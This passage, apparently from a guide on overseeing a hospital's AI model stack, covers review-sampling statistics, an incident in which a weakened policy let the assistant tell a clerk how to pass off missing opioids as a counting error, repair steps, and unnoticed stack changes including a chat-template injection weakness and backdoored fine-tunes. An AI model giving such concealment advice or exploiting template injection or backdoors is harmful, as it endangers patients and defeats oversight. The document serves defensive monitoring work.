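Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of the hospital's requests ends in a harmful answer that no layer flags. That is 10 leaks a day. Reviewers read 500 of the 100,000 daily exchanges, chosen at random, which takes nearly two full-time staff at a minute each. The number of leaks they can expect to find each day is:

500 × 1/10,000 = 0.05, or one every 20 days on average

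The hospital could go much longer without finding a leak. The chance of finding none in n days is 0.9999^(500n), which falls to 0.05 at n ≈ 60. The hospital therefore has to wait about 60 days to be 95% sure of finding at least one, and by then about 600 leaks will have happened.

Rarer leaks take even longer to detect. In the test of 600 harmful requests, 2% got past every layer. If the hospital receives 50 harmful requests a day and they leak at that rate, it has one leak a day, and the same review would need about 600 days.

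Reviewers can find leaks faster by reading more of the exchanges that look risky. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 unflagged daily exchanges have high risk scores, and these contain 6 of the 10 leaks. The other 4 are among the remaining 95,000.

| 500 daily reviews | Days to be 95% sure of finding any leak | Days to be 95% sure of finding one in the low-risk group |
|---|---|---|
| All chosen at random | 60 | 150 |
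| 250 high-risk, 250 low-risk | 10 | 285 |
| 400 high-risk, 100 low-risk | 6 | 710 |
| 500 high-risk | 5 | Never |

Targeting helps only with leaks that score as risky. A score from the guard that passed the requests will tend to rank that guard's worst mistakes as safe. A score from a different guard is better, but the guards Karne tested all did worse on requests with an implied aim, so another guard may miss the same leaks. The even split in the second row seems a sensible start for the hospital, because it cuts the wait to find a first leak to 10 days and still covers the low-risk group.

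Targeted samples also give a misleading leak rate unless the team corrects for the targeting. With 400 high-risk and 100 low-risk reviews, about 1 in 1,000 of the exchanges reviewed would be a leak, ten times the true rate. Dobi and colleagues correct for this by giving an item less weight the more likely the system was to select it. They also give every item some chance of selection, even if it has no risk score. For the hospital, each leak found in the high-risk group would count as 12.5 leaks (5,000 ÷ 400), and each one found in the low-risk group would count as 950 (95,000 ÷ 100).

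The corrected rate is right on average but can be far off in any one period. Over 60 days, reviewers would find, on average, about 29 high-risk leaks and 0.25 low-risk ones. Usually they would find no low-risk leaks and would estimate 6 leaks a day instead of the true 10. If they found one, the estimate would rise to about 22.

When leaks are this rare, reviewers' mistakes can outnumber them. If reviewers wrongly call 1 harmless exchange in 1,000 a leak, 60 days of random review will turn up about 30 false alarms and 3 real leaks. A second person should therefore confirm each reported leak before anyone acts on the total. Dobi and colleagues similarly treat a sudden rise as suspect until experts have rechecked the items that contributed most to it.

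### From a leak to a repair

A reviewer reading the random sample finds that the assistant told a clerk how to make a missing box of opioids look like a counting error. The log shows that the pharmacy changed the classifiers' policy 12 days earlier, after complaints about blocked questions on stock audits.

1. **Contain it.** The administrator on call restores the old policy and suspends the clerk's account, then copies the log and settings before anyone changes them further. Cornelißen recommends the same order for a server that strangers have entered: cut off access, then save the logs and model list before deleting anything.
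2. **Reproduce it.** The team sends the request 20 times to a test copy with the versions recorded in the log. The model answers 14 times, so the leak was not a rare accident.
3. **Find which layers missed it and why.** The team runs each layer separately. Both classifiers pass the exchange under the new policy and block it under the old one. One edit had weakened two layers at once.
4. **Look for other cases.** The team runs the old policy on every logged exchange about drug stocks since the edit, and reads those that it would have blocked. There are three more leaks, and the wards concerned recount their opioids.
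5. **Choose a repair.** The chief pharmacist rewrites the policy to allow questions about carrying out an audit but not about concealing a loss.
6. **Retest the whole stack.** The test includes harmless audit questions, since the old policy blocked too many of them.
7. **Tell the others.** The developer receives the request and settings, without patient details, because its model answered. The guard applied the policy as written, so its maker has nothing to correct. The hospital also checks whether it must report the incident by law, because some deadlines are as short as 72 hours.

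If the guard had instead misread a clear policy, the hospital could add a fixed rule while it retrained the guard or looked for a better one. Replacing the model makes sense when it fails across a whole subject, but this takes the longest and introduces unfamiliar failures.

The hospital should then check that the repair works in daily use. Waiting for the ordinary random sample would take months, so reviewers can read 300 new exchanges about drug stocks instead. If none is a leak, the leak rate for that subject is probably below 1%.

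### How fast each party can act

These times are rough estimates for the hospital.

| Party | What it can do | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital administrator on call | Suspend an account, restore an old policy or switch off the assistant | Minutes |
| Hosting company, if the hospital rented its servers | Disconnect a server | Hours |
| Chief pharmacist | Rewrite the policy | An afternoon, plus several days of retesting |
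| Maker of the guard model | Retrain the guard and publish a new version | Weeks or months, if it chooses to |
| Developer | Retrain the model and publish new weights | Months, if it chooses to |

Xu and colleagues found that owners of open servers rarely install published fixes. They tracked addresses running versions of Ollama with known security flaws. Depending on the flaw, only 0.43% to 2.90% had upgraded by the end of the study, while 30% to 65% had disappeared. For most of the flaws, vulnerable versions became less common mainly because new servers ran newer software. The owners in this study had carelessly left their servers open, so a hospital's IT department should do better, but it still needs someone responsible for checking for new versions.

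Hosting companies could do more. Ten of them accounted for 47% of the exposure Xu and colleagues observed, and each could detect exposed model servers on its own network and warn the customer. The hospital would not get a warning this way because it runs its own machines.

### Changes that alter the stack unnoticed

The policy edit caused a leak because the pharmacy treated it as a document change and skipped the retest in the launch plan. Other changes are just as easy to overlook.

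| Change | Why people may not notice it | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| New guard version | A routine software update installs it | Chief pharmacist |
| Edited policy | Only the wording changes | Chief pharmacist, after a colleague has checked it |
| New fine-tune or compressed copy | The model keeps its name | Head of digital services |
| Cheaper way of running the model | Ordinary answers may look just as good | Head of digital services |
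| New chat template | The weights stay the same | Head of digital services |
| Shorter log retention or fewer reviews | Nothing changes for users | Information security manager |

All but the last require the full test, after which the chief executive decides whether to accept the remaining risk, as at launch.

The cheaper way of running a model is probably the least familiar of these. Many large models consist of smaller networks called experts and use only some of them for each word. Using fewer experts saves computing, but *SafeStart* (2026) finds that it can also make a model less safe, an effect that had been overlooked. The hospital therefore has good reason to treat such a setting as a change of model.

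A chat template turns the conversation into the single text that the model reads. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) describes a weakness that could have let an outsider add hidden instructions to this template that would affect every later conversation. NVIDIA fixed the weakness on macOS and Linux but gave Windows users only a warning. Nobody had reported an actual attack by late August. A digital fingerprint of the weights would not reveal such a change. The hospital should also fingerprint the template, policy, thresholds and settings, compare these fingerprints every night with those of the approved versions, and alert the information security manager to any difference.

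Fine-tunes from a contractor need particular care because someone could have trained in a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) tested an AI reviewer that reads a one-page summary of what a fine-tune changed. A typical review took 12 seconds. The reviewer missed seven tampered updates, usually because the page contained little evidence, and wrongly flagged 12 clean ones. The review is fast enough to be worth running, but a pass is not enough to approve a fine-tune.

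In an emergency, the administrator on call should be able to make the stack stricter without waiting for approval. That change should expire after a few days unless someone has tested how many harmless questions it blocks.
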